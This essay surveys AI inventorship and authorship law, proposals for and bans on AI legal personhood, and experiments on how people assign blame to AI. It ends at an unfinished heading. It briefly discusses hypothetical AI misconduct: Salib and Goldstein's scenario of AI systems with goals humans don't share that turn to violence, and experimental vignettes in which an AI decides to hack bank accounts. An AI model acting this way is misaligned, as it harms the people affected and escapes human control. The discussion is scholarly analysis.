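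The Federal Circuit came closest to discussing the machine itself when it considered the inventor's oath. Inventors must normally swear that they believe they are the original inventor, which makes them answerable for the application. Thaler signed on DABUS's behalf. The court noted that nothing in the record showed an AI system could form beliefs, and said it was not deciding whether one could.

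The leading British decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and all five judges agreed that an inventor must be a natural person. Thaler argued that he was entitled to the patents anyway because he owned DABUS, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The judges replied that the rule about calves applies to physical things, and a design for a container is not one.

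Lord Kitchin's conclusion in the judgment that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention" is easy to misread. He was using "devise" in the statute's sense, in which only people can devise an invention. He had accepted for the purposes of the appeal that DABUS generated both designs on its own, and had explained that he would say "create" or "generate" to avoid prejudging whether it had "devised" or "invented" anything. He also pointed out that the question whether DABUS had really made the inventions had "never been investigated", because the patent office had to take Thaler's word for it. The judgment is therefore not evidence for or against DABUS's ability to invent.

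Lord Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, which campaigns for his applications, Thaler later tried a similar argument, asking to be listed as inventor on the ground that he had caused the inventions to be made, but the High Court turned him down in 2025. Haug Partners' *Swiss court signals more lenient approach to AI inventions* reports that a Swiss court also refused to accept DABUS as inventor, but ordered the patent office to continue examining the application with Thaler as inventor. The court held that someone can qualify as an inventor by contributing substantially to the AI's data processing, recognising that the result is a patentable invention and applying for the patent.

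South Africa granted the patent. Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines* reports that patent 2021/03242, which the patent office published in July 2021, lists DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. The grant is very weak evidence of the recognition that Mind Matters feared. Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* explains that South African patent law does not define "inventor" and that the office grants any application whose formalities are in order, without examining its substance. Anyone may still challenge the patent in court.

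Many critics called the grant an oversight. The Conversation's *South Africa grants a patent listing AI as the inventor* disagrees, and IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) reports a legal defence by the scholars Thaldar and Naidoo, who argue that South African courts interpret a statute by its purpose. They could be right about the law, but naming DABUS would still be a conclusion about the purpose of patents, and no official tested what the machine could do. Under the inference test, the patent gives Thaler the consequences of the role but leaves the machine's abilities as uncertain as the refusals did.

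### A human author by fiction

British copyright law might have helped Thaler if he had been claiming a picture. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work "shall be taken to be" the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* quotes the section in full.

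The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes computer-generated works as "created without a human author". Section 9(3) therefore treats a human as the author of something that no human authored. This is a legal fiction about the human, and it gives the machine no role. The law could drop the fiction and say "whoever arranges for a computer to make a picture owns the copyright in it", with much the same effect. The section openly separates owning a work from originating it, so being an author under section 9(3) does not imply any artistic skill.

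It is less clear who that author is. If someone types a request into an image generator, either she or the company that built and trained the system might have made the necessary arrangements. The government's consultation found that the provision was uncertain and that few people relied on it, according to Mondaq.

In March 2026 the government proposed removing the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while it continued to monitor how people use it. Works that humans make with AI assistance would keep their copyright. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) concludes that removal looks likely but that the government has deferred the decision.

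The reason for removal is that copyright exists to encourage human creativity. The D.C. Circuit similarly observed that machines do not respond to economic incentives, so a ban on machine authors would not make them produce less. Thaler replied that the people who build and run the machines do respond to incentives. That is true, but they can already claim rights in work they make with AI, so the dispute is only about output to which no human contributed enough to count as an author. The government's position does not depend on how good the machines' pictures are.

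### Who answers for a paper or a proof

Science journals have been more explicit about their reasons. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. In 2023 it added that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. A chatbot might meet the first two conditions but would still fail the last. It may still have contributed to the paper, and authors have to disclose how they used it.

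Journals do publish papers by people who died before publication, and their co-authors answer for them. The dead authors could have been called to account when they did the work, and their reputations depended on doing it honestly. Nothing comparable restrains a chatbot, which weakens the argument that human co-authors could answer for it in the same way.

At least one venue, an online conference called Agents4Science, has instead asked for papers with an AI system as first author. Researchers at Stanford helped to organise it in October 2025, and it also used AI reviewers. The organisers used "author" to record who had done most of the work. Readers can't send a complaint to an AI first author, and the label is only as reliable as the submitters' account of what the AI did.

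The three parts are even easier to tell apart in mathematics. Suppose a team publishes a proof of a conjecture, and the decisive idea came from AI software. Nobody owns the result, because copyright covers a proof's wording but not the theorem, and mathematical truths cannot be patented. The software originated the decisive idea, at least in the sense that the idea was new and came from nowhere else. If originating an idea also requires understanding it, we would need the kind of evidence discussed earlier to say whether the software originated this one. A mathematician who found a gap in the proof would write to the team, not the software.

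When a computer checks a proof, people have less to answer for, because a reader who trusts the checking program need not trust the author. But someone still has to vouch that the statement the computer checked is the conjecture itself and not a weaker statement that resembles it.

### Judging by functional equivalence

All these rules assume that one can tell what the human did from what the machine did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that this is often impossible. A writer might work with a chatbot for a year, during which it adapts to her style, she picks up some of its phrases, and each rewrites the other's drafts. Nobody could then say where a particular sentence came from. Under the Copyright Office's present approach, she must identify her own contribution, and she may lose protection for anything she can't trace to herself.

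They propose that when human and AI contributions can't be separated despite reasonable record-keeping, the law should treat them as equivalent. The rights would go to the human who directed the work, provided she identified herself, was ready to produce records such as prompts and edits, and certified that she had reviewed the final version. A challenger could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the machine had worked alone. For patents, the inventor would be whoever organised the AI's search, verified the result and put it into practice, even if the AI supplied the crucial idea. In the United States this would take new legislation.

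Mukherjee and Chang say that this is a practical default, not a claim that humans and machines are morally equal. They acknowledge critics who fear that it would devalue human creativity or lead towards rights for machines, which need no incentive to create. They answer that every right in their scheme belongs to a human, and compare the scheme to section 9(3), which also gives the rights to a person regardless of who had the ideas.

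This answers the worry about machine rights, but their argument has a different weakness. They reject separate rules for separable and inseparable work because they think courts could not consistently decide which kind each work was. Yet their own presumption applies only when the contributions can't be separated, so somebody has to make the same decision. They could reply that their version settles doubtful cases in advance in the human's favour. That is an advantage, but it also helps applicants whose records are detailed enough to look reasonable but too muddled to show that the machine did nearly everything.

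The scheme would also change what the titles show about humans. When an American patent names a chemist as inventor now, that is fairly good evidence that she thought of the invention, because the law requires it and a rival can have the patent struck down if it isn't true. Under functional equivalence, the same title would show that she had organised the search and checked the answer. Patent offices might reasonably decide to reward that, and Mukherjee and Chang would require her to disclose the AI's part to the patent office. But an employer who read "inventor" on her CV would need to know which rule had applied.

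## Does legal personhood say anything about moral status?

Some legal roles are open only to legal persons. A program can't be a legal agent because it can't owe anyone a duty, and the D.C. Circuit rejected a machine as an author partly because machines can't own property. Legislators could remove both obstacles by making AI systems legal persons. Calling them persons would probably mislead more people about their moral status than calling software a driver does, because in everyday speech a person is someone others can wrong.

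### An idol, a river and a woman called Amy

In 1925 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from British India, considered a dispute in a family whose members took turns worshipping an idol. One of them wanted to move it to his own house for his turn. The judges held that the idol was a legal person whose wishes about its location should count, and they sent the case back so that someone outside the dispute could speak for it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites the case as an example of a court rearranging the rights and duties of the people around an object. A judge can do this without believing that the idol has any wishes.

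New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The river is sacred to the Māori who live along it, and two guardians act for it, one nominated by Māori and one by the government. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person is, strictly, an organisation of people with duties towards the river, since Parliament could abolish the legal person, but not the river, by repealing an Act.

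Whether ships are legal persons is disputed. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, counts them as legal persons in American law because people can sue the ship itself. Alexander and colleagues reply that such lawsuits are only a way to bind owners who are absent or unknown. The United States sued 135 packages of a powder for curing drunkenness in 1941, though nobody considered the powder a person.

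The law has also refused full personhood to people who plainly had moral status. In 1859 Amy, an enslaved woman in Virginia, stood trial for stealing mail under a federal law that applied to "any person". Chief Justice Roger Taney held that she was a person under that law. Liebman recounts his reasoning that a slave was "a person, and also property", who had to obey the law while the law protected her owner. The court accepted that Amy could be guilty of theft, so it had no excuse for doubting that others could wrong her.

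In 2022, New York's highest court refused to order the release of an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo. The court held that habeas corpus, the remedy for unlawful imprisonment, protects only human beings, but it agreed that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion.

Legal status can exceed or fall short of moral status, and Saudi Arabia has provided examples of both. In 2017 it announced that a humanoid robot called Sophia was a citizen, at a time when Saudi women needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many of their civil rights. Liebman notes that the government has never published a document confirming the robot's citizenship.

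### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki argues that the usual definition of a legal person as anything with legal rights or duties doesn't match how courts use the term. On one theory, rights protect people's choices. Newborns can't make choices, so they would have no rights, yet courts treat them as persons. On the rival theory, rights protect interests. Animals would have some rights because cruelty laws protect them, yet American courts refuse to call them persons.

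Kurki instead treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate legal positions. Some are passive, such as owning property or being protected from violence, and a baby can have them. Others are active, such as making contracts or answering for a crime. No single position is necessary or sufficient for legal personhood. The table applies this view roughly to five cases. Its last column, on moral status, follows ordinary opinion and isn't part of Kurki's theory.

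| | Owns property | Makes contracts | Answers in court for its acts | Others can own it | Others can wrong it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through shares | Probably not |
| Enslaved person in the US before the Civil War | Generally not | Generally not | Yes, for crimes | Yes | Yes |
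| Dog | Only through a trust | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody could work out the last column from the others, as the rows for the company and the baby show.

The rights, duties and other legal positions that make up personhood are separable, so legislators could give AI systems only a few of them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, treating personhood as something societies confer to solve practical problems. For example, a trading program could hold a deposit that courts used to compensate anyone it cheated, while its owner could still delete it. People might well call the program a person, but they would know only that it had a deposit, not whether it had moral status.

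The legal scholar Ngaire Naffine divides writers on legal personhood into legalists and realists. Legalists see legal personhood as a technical device that lets something act in law and doesn't have to resemble anything outside the law. Realists think the law should recognise beings who already are persons because of some real trait, though they differ on whether that trait is reason, the sanctity of human life or the capacity to suffer. The lawyer Steven Wise, a realist, argued that some animals have minds complex enough to give them an interest in liberty, and that courts should therefore treat them as persons.

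For a Legalist, legal personhood is no evidence of moral status. Realists want it to reflect moral status, but they must admit that lawmakers often get it wrong, as they did with Amy. Either way, we need to know why lawmakers granted or refused legal personhood. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons, such as making trade easier, from inherent ones, which appeal to what an entity deserves. Legislators usually had instrumental reasons for making companies persons.

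### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots and civil liability. Its members worried that if a robot learned new behaviour after leaving the factory and injured someone, the victim might be unable to prove that anyone was at fault. They asked the European Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, "a specific legal status for robots". The most sophisticated robots could then be "electronic persons", responsible for "making good any damage they may cause". This status might also apply when robots made decisions on their own or dealt independently with other people.

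The reasons for the proposal were instrumental, and it did not address robots' interests. But the resolution invited misunderstanding by opening with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. Chesterman groups it with Sophia's citizenship as a publicity stunt, which seems harsh because the proposal was the last item on a list of insurance schemes.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They considered several models for a robot's legal status, and argued that basing it on the natural person would give robots human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, that would conflict with the rights of humans. This objection depends on reading "person" as "human being". A robot could owe compensation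 without having any dignity, just as a company can.

Their other objections hold up better. They pointed out that a company has humans who direct it, which a robot treated as a company might not. They also argued that a trust, in which one person manages property for another, would still need a human trustee and wouldn't settle who was liable. Both arguments still work if we replace "electronic person" with "registered liability unit".

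The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a separate objection in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that legislators could make AI systems legal persons, but argued that people harmed by such systems might have nobody to hold to account. Chesterman applies the point to a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

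The law could require every electronic person to hold money or insurance, but insurance could compensate victims without the robot being a person. The worry also applies to legal persons made up entirely of humans and states. After the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments, ran out of money in 1985, English courts held that its creditors couldn't collect from the member states because the council was a separate legal person.

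The Commission didn't take up the proposal. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because someone had almost always built, deployed or interfered with a system that caused harm.

### Could one kind of personhood lead to another?

Alexander and colleagues think that people who discuss "giving rights" to AI often confuse two kinds of person. Law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can dissolve them when they stop being useful, but it merely recognises non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights rest on what they already are. On this view, legislators should ask what suits everyone else when they create a fictional person, and what the being deserves when they recognise a non-fictional one.

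Alexander and colleagues compare three classifications for future AI systems: object, fictional person and non-fictional person. Their standard is legal coherence, which means that rules should fit together without contradictions or improvised exceptions. They find that today's systems should remain objects. But if much more humanlike robots became companions, and people tried to marry them, leave them money or set them free, courts couldn't make sense of this while treating the robots as objects. The researchers tentatively conclude that the most humanlike systems should be non-fictional persons, with rights that the state can't easily withdraw. They think fictional personhood would solve some of these problems and create others.

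Non-fictional personhood is supposed to recognise what a being deserves, but Alexander and colleagues argue only from coherence and deliberately avoid assuming that AI systems will be sentient. If legislators followed them, an AI system could hold the same kind of legal status as a human being even though nobody had decided whether it could suffer. Inferring from this that the system had moral status would be a reasonable mistake, because this kind of personhood exists largely to recognise moral status.

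Alexander and Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that AI systems could have strong rights and people could still switch off dangerous ones, if the law balances rights against one another and gives AI systems due process. Human rights already work somewhat like this, as when governments confine people during an epidemic.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, distinguish natural from juristic personhood and oppose both for AI. They argue that a being deserves natural personhood only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes experiences that are good or bad for it. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would not be of this kind, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms. Juristic personhood, which companies have, doesn't require consciousness,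 but they fear that granting it to AI would gradually lead to humanlike rights. They are particularly concerned about a plan under discussion in Delaware for companies run entirely by an AI agent.

Alexander and colleagues insist that there is no "upgrading" a fictional person into a non-fictional one. This doesn't answer Hoel and Aguirre's prediction about what people will do, because legislators could still make that invalid inference and pass laws based on it. The American judges whom Dewey criticised made a similar inference about companies.

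Companies are good evidence for part of this prediction, since they gained constitutional rights that few people had planned to give them. But after more than a century almost nobody believes that a company can suffer, so their legal gains didn't turn into moral status. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) gives two reasons to expect AI to go further. People find it much easier to see a chatbot as human, and a chatbot can argue for its own rights. Both are plausible, but nobody has yet seen what happens when a chatbot with some legal rights asks for more. Hoel adds that AI systems are easy to copy, so a right to vote would soon let them outvote all humans combined.

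Other writers favour some form of personhood for AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AI systems with human-level abilities to have goals that humans don't share, which could lead to violence. They propose giving such systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. Their reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side gets 3 from peace, 4 from striking first, 1 from open conflict and 0 from being struck without striking back. Each side then does better by striking, whatever the other does. If the two sides could trade under enforceable contracts, peace might be worth 5 to each, and neither would gain by striking a peaceful partner. Each would still strike if it expected the other to, so rights would make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

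This argument requires AI systems to plan ahead and respond to incentives, but not to feel anything. If legislators granted legal personhood for this reason, their decision would reflect a belief about what the systems could do, not about their moral status. The argument's main weakness is that a hostile system could use property rights to gather power. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises this danger, but notes that a sufficiently powerful system might gather power without legal rights.

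### Laws that refuse personhood

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022, though its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was more worried about rights for animals and nature. The first draft denied personhood to "animals", which Nichols soon changed to "nonhuman animals", apparently because she noticed that the original wording included humans. A new sentence preserved the personhood of companies. Nichols told colleagues that a planned robot brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had suggested this.

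A 2024 Utah law forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, land, weather or astronomical objects, among other things. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, said the bill "identifies personhood as a human being". He was using the word in its everyday sense, but the law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other person under state law, a category that includes companies.

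Utah senator Michael Kennedy was open to giving the Great Salt Lake a legal right to "be functional", but not "rights to be a person". He seems to have objected more to the word "person" than to the rights the lake would get, presumably because he thought the word put the lake on a level with human beings.

AI Frontiers lists four states that ban AI personhood: Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee. North Dakota probably doesn't belong on the list, because its legislators removed the ban from their bill and passed only a general definition of "person", as Liebman points out. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, also defines "person", but its definition expressly excludes AI, software and machines, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Its sponsors gave practical reasons, citing robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that had run for office (Tennessee House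 Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

These laws change little for now, since no American court treats AI as a person. They mainly stop judges from doing so later. They also don't settle whether software may run a company, which would still be a legal person.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes laws that deny AI personhood for settling the question permanently, with no expiry date or provision for scientific review. The laws aren't strictly permanent, since a later legislature can repeal them. The objection about scientific review applies only to some reasons for refusing personhood. Legislators who only want humans to pay for the harm that AI causes don't need a theory of consciousness, and no discovery about machine minds would prove them wrong. But legislators who refuse because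 they think a machine could never matter morally are relying on a claim that could turn out to be false.

### Can legislators declare a machine nonsentient?

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than the laws in Idaho and Utah. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, it would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all legal purposes" and forbid anyone to recognise them as conscious or self-aware. The bill's text (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*) defines AI to include any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", so the declaration would also cover future systems. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. Legislators in Missouri and Wisconsin have introduced similar bills.

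Legal personhood exists only within a legal system, so an AI system could become a legal person when a company moves it from a server in Ohio to one in Indiana, if the two states have different rules. But the move wouldn't change whether the system could feel pain. Legislators' decisions determine who counts as a legal person, but not whether something is sentient. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes the same point about consciousness.

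A defender of the bill could answer that the words "for all legal purposes" make this a deeming provision, an instruction to treat AI systems as if they were nonsentient. Such an instruction can't be false, just as the German rule about unborn heirs can't be. This is probably the best reading. But the instruction would still apply if researchers later found strong evidence that some system suffered, and a judge in a case about cruelty to that system would have to ignore the evidence. Fuller's warning about fictions that people come to believe also applies, since many Ohioans would hear only that their state had found AI to be nonsentient.

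The declaration also doesn't help achieve the bill's main practical aim. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts should be clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Legislators can achieve that by making humans and companies liable. Sentience doesn't determine who can be liable, since companies can be liable without feeling anything and dogs, which feel a great deal, can't.

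Claggett's other reason is religious. He believes that only humans are made in the image of God, and AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". The comparison is awkward for this bill, because donkeys are sentient. On his view, humans would still differ from everything else even if machines could feel, so he could drop the declaration without giving up any of his beliefs about humans.

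Legislators sometimes need a default rule while scientists disagree. They could tell courts to presume that AI systems aren't sentient unless a party proves otherwise, or set a date for reviewing the rule. Either approach would let courts decide cases without committing them to the same answer about systems built decades from now.

### When the reasons are informative

As with the driving exam, Bayes' theorem implies that a grant of legal personhood is evidence of moral status only if lawmakers would have been less likely to make it for a system that had none. The European Parliament wanted to compensate victims, and that reason would have applied whether or not robots could suffer, so a grant on that basis would not have been evidence for or against their moral status. Idaho's refusal to grant personhood isn't evidence either, since its legislators didn't investigate whether AI could matter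 morally.

The content of a legal person's rights can be a clue to its moral status. A right to own property makes sense for a company, whereas a protection against cruelty suggests that somebody thought the holder could suffer. But lawmakers might forbid cruelty to robots for Kant's reason for opposing cruelty to animals, that it could make people crueller to one another.

Lawmakers might also grant an AI system rights because it had pleaded for them movingly. Chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so one could learn to plead well whether or not it felt anything. Such a grant would be weak evidence of moral status unless someone had found a way to tell whether the system felt anything.

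A grant is more informative when lawmakers ask whether the entity can be harmed and look for evidence before they answer. Britain's Parliament came close to this with the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which requires attention to animals' welfare in government policy. The bill originally covered only animals with backbones. Ministers added octopuses, crabs and their relatives because of a government-commissioned review of more than 300 studies, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. None of these animals became a legal person. The Act gives some reason to believe that crabs are sentient, but the evidence is in the studies and would be just as good if Parliament had voted the other way.

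## Do role words change whom people credit and blame?

If a law calls software a driver or an agent, jurors and customers who hear the word may blame the software, making the company behind it seem less at fault than it is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, warns that companies could escape blame by pointing to their AI "agent". It adds that researchers still need controlled studies to find out how much such language matters.

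Psychologists usually test this with short invented stories. They divide people at random into groups, give each group a differently worded version of the same story, and ask who was responsible. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording probably caused the difference. The experiments have had conflicting results, partly because the stories often differ in more than their wording.

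### A portrait with several makers

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate, and told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. A Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and sold the picture. The collective had apparently relied on code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer, had put online. Barrat received none of the money.

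Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case in an experiment, reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* About 320 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, read how an artwork came about. One group read about a tool that a human artist used, and the other about an AI artist that acted by itself. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, the second group also gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one.

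Each of the three differences in responsibility was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, so the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal. Both groups considered the artist the most accountable of the humans.

The result doesn't quite fit the worry about companies, because the technologist, the closest thing in the story to an AI company, got more responsibility when the AI sounded like an agent. Participants may have reasoned that if the machine did the creative work, whoever built it deserves more of the credit. The pattern was much the same whether the artwork sold at auction or broke copyright law.

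The main weakness, which Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, is that the AI in the second story made more decisions as well as having human-like traits. Readers who gave it more responsibility may have been responding to what it did, not to the words used to describe it.

### Dr. A.I.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to changing only the wording. Earlier psychologists had found that readers blame Mrs Smith more for a fire, and think she should pay more, if they read "she toppled the candle" rather than "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor asked whether grammar affects blame in the same way when the subject is software.

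In their story, a company called Health A.I. releases a medical chatbot, Dr. A.I., which recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, Dr. A.I. generated a recommendation, with no mention of an error. This difference is a small flaw in the design, because mentioning an error could itself invite blame.

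The participants were 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

| Average responsibility | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Dr. A.I. | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording changed the AI's average by less than a point, and individual answers typically differed from that average by about 35 points. Experience with AI mattered much more. The least experienced quarter of the students gave Dr. A.I. an average of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

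When Petersen and Almor fitted a statistical model that took each student's experience into account, the agent wording led students with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible, but not the others. An effect like this may not show up in the averages. If the wording added five points among novices and subtracted five among an equal number of experienced students, the overall average would not change.

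The finding is plausible because someone with no settled idea of how a chatbot works may adopt the picture a sentence suggests. Petersen and Almor cite two earlier studies of factory robots that fit this explanation. Factory workers found a robot more human-like when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during lunch, but technology students did not.

They also conclude that students at every level of experience held the company less responsible in the agent version. This is harder to accept, since the company's raw average was nearly three points higher in that version. In a model of this kind, the main effect of the wording normally describes people at the zero point of the experience scale. It can therefore differ from the average, but it doesn't show that the effect holds at every level of experience.

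The signs of the estimates are also a problem. For both the AI and the company, the estimate for wording is negative and the estimate for wording combined with experience is positive. Unless the two models coded the versions differently, the effects run in the same direction, and the novices held both the AI and the company more responsible in the agent version. That would fit the raw averages and resemble what happened to the technologist in the art experiment.

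The study gives some support to the idea that wording matters more to people who know little about AI. If wording made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about three times in 100, and Petersen and Almor ran several such tests on a fairly small sample. Someone should repeat the study with more people and a wider range of experience. The study is very weak evidence that agent language leads people to hold companies less responsible, and both groups gave the company the most responsibility.

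### A single label

The cleanest test of a label is in *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023). In one of its stories, a metal rod impales a worker's shoulder during a conveyor belt repair at a car plant. Some readers were told that an "autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others that a "fabrication machine" was. The story was otherwise the same for both groups.

Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 stories about such accidents and ran the experiment twice, with 145 and 143 people. Each person read eight, half with robots and half with machines. On a seven-point scale, people blamed robots about 0.3 points more than machines. They also credited robots with about 0.3 points more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control and planning.

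In the first experiment, participants also rated a human manager who was responsible for safety. They blamed the manager almost equally in both cases, with a difference of 0.03 points. People who blamed the robot a little more did not blame the manager any less.

These participants may not have made a mistake. Things people call autonomous robots usually do decide more for themselves than things people call machines, so the label is some evidence about the equipment in the story. Similarly, we learn more from "a guard dog bit him" than from "a dog bit him".

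In a third experiment, Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about a military robot involved in the death of a girl during a raid, and described its abilities directly. When the robot had better sensors and less human oversight, the blame people gave it rose from 2.95 to 3.53 out of seven. Blame for the officer who ordered its use stayed at about 5.0, and blame for its operator didn't change significantly.

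In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a study from Vanderbilt University, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost someone money. The adviser was an AI described in human terms, an AI described in mechanical terms, or a person. Whether the AI was described in human or mechanical terms made no significant difference by itself, but participants blamed the person less than the AI advisers.

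This is consistent with Dawtry and Callan, who found a small effect. Their participants each rated both robots and machines over several stories, which makes slight differences easier to detect. The Vanderbilt participants each read one story, so that study could easily have missed a slight difference. Together, the two results suggest that a label by itself has a small effect, if any.

### Tools that share the credit

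Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) give a reason to doubt that getting people to think of AI as a tool would avoid the problem. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, they told 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either on or off, and the car either crashed or narrowly avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

When the car crashed, the AI's rating was 47 points higher when it was on than when it was off, and the driver's was 28 points lower. When the car avoided the crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher and the driver's 43 points lower. The AI got far more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. Yet when Longin and colleagues asked participants what the system was, they mostly called it a tool.

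Participants may have meant only that the AI helped cause the outcome, one of the senses of "responsible" in Hart's story of the drunken captain. We can say that a smoke alarm was responsible for saving a family without admiring the alarm. But this can't be the full explanation, because participants' ratings of blame and praise followed the same pattern.

In a follow-up, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI in the story with an ordinary warning device and tested 194 other people. This time, people did not shift responsibility from the driver to the device. But the follow-up included only the crash, so it did not test whether an ordinary device also gets credit for preventing one. The AI's effect was largest in that case, and the smoke alarm explanation is most natural there.

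Longin and colleagues also considered whether the word "assistant" had made the AI seem more like an agent. They doubted it, because participants held a system that spoke to the driver no more responsible than one that vibrated the steering wheel. But both systems were called "assistants", so comparing them can't show whether the word had an effect. Testing that would take a third group who read about a "warning system".

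### Changing what the software does

The effects are much larger when the software makes more of the decisions. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 participants read one of three versions of a scenario in which an AI hacks bank accounts to make money, then rated blame from 0 to 100.

| Who made the decisions | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
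|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Letting the AI choose the method raised the blame it received by about a quarter of the scale. The label "autonomous robot" raised blame by only about a twentieth of Dawtry and Callan's scale. The stories differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people respond mainly to what a system does.

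People also blame a human more than an AI for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose the hacking, the human's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that chose it.

Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments came closer to testing a change of wording. They described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. They compared separately recruited groups, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a defence lawyer might help a client more by describing the parts of an AI system in detail than by calling the system an agent.

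In these stories everyone knows who chose to do wrong, but in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied cases where it is unclear who was at fault. A bank employee processes loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit finds that the team made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but doesn't establish which member made it.

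Across four experiments with 1,801 people, participants assigned an employee between 7 and 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the employee's partner was an AI rather than a human colleague. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the first experiment, people paired with an AI assigned themselves 48 points, and people paired with a colleague assigned themselves 41. Participants saw the AI as less free to make its own choices, which partly explained the difference.

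People did not split responsibility with the AI systems in these experiments as they would with a colleague, even though all the systems were members of a "team". Nyilasy and colleagues didn't test whether people would have blamed the AI even less if it had been office software. They also studied only banking and did not register their analysis plans in advance.

### Why the results conflict

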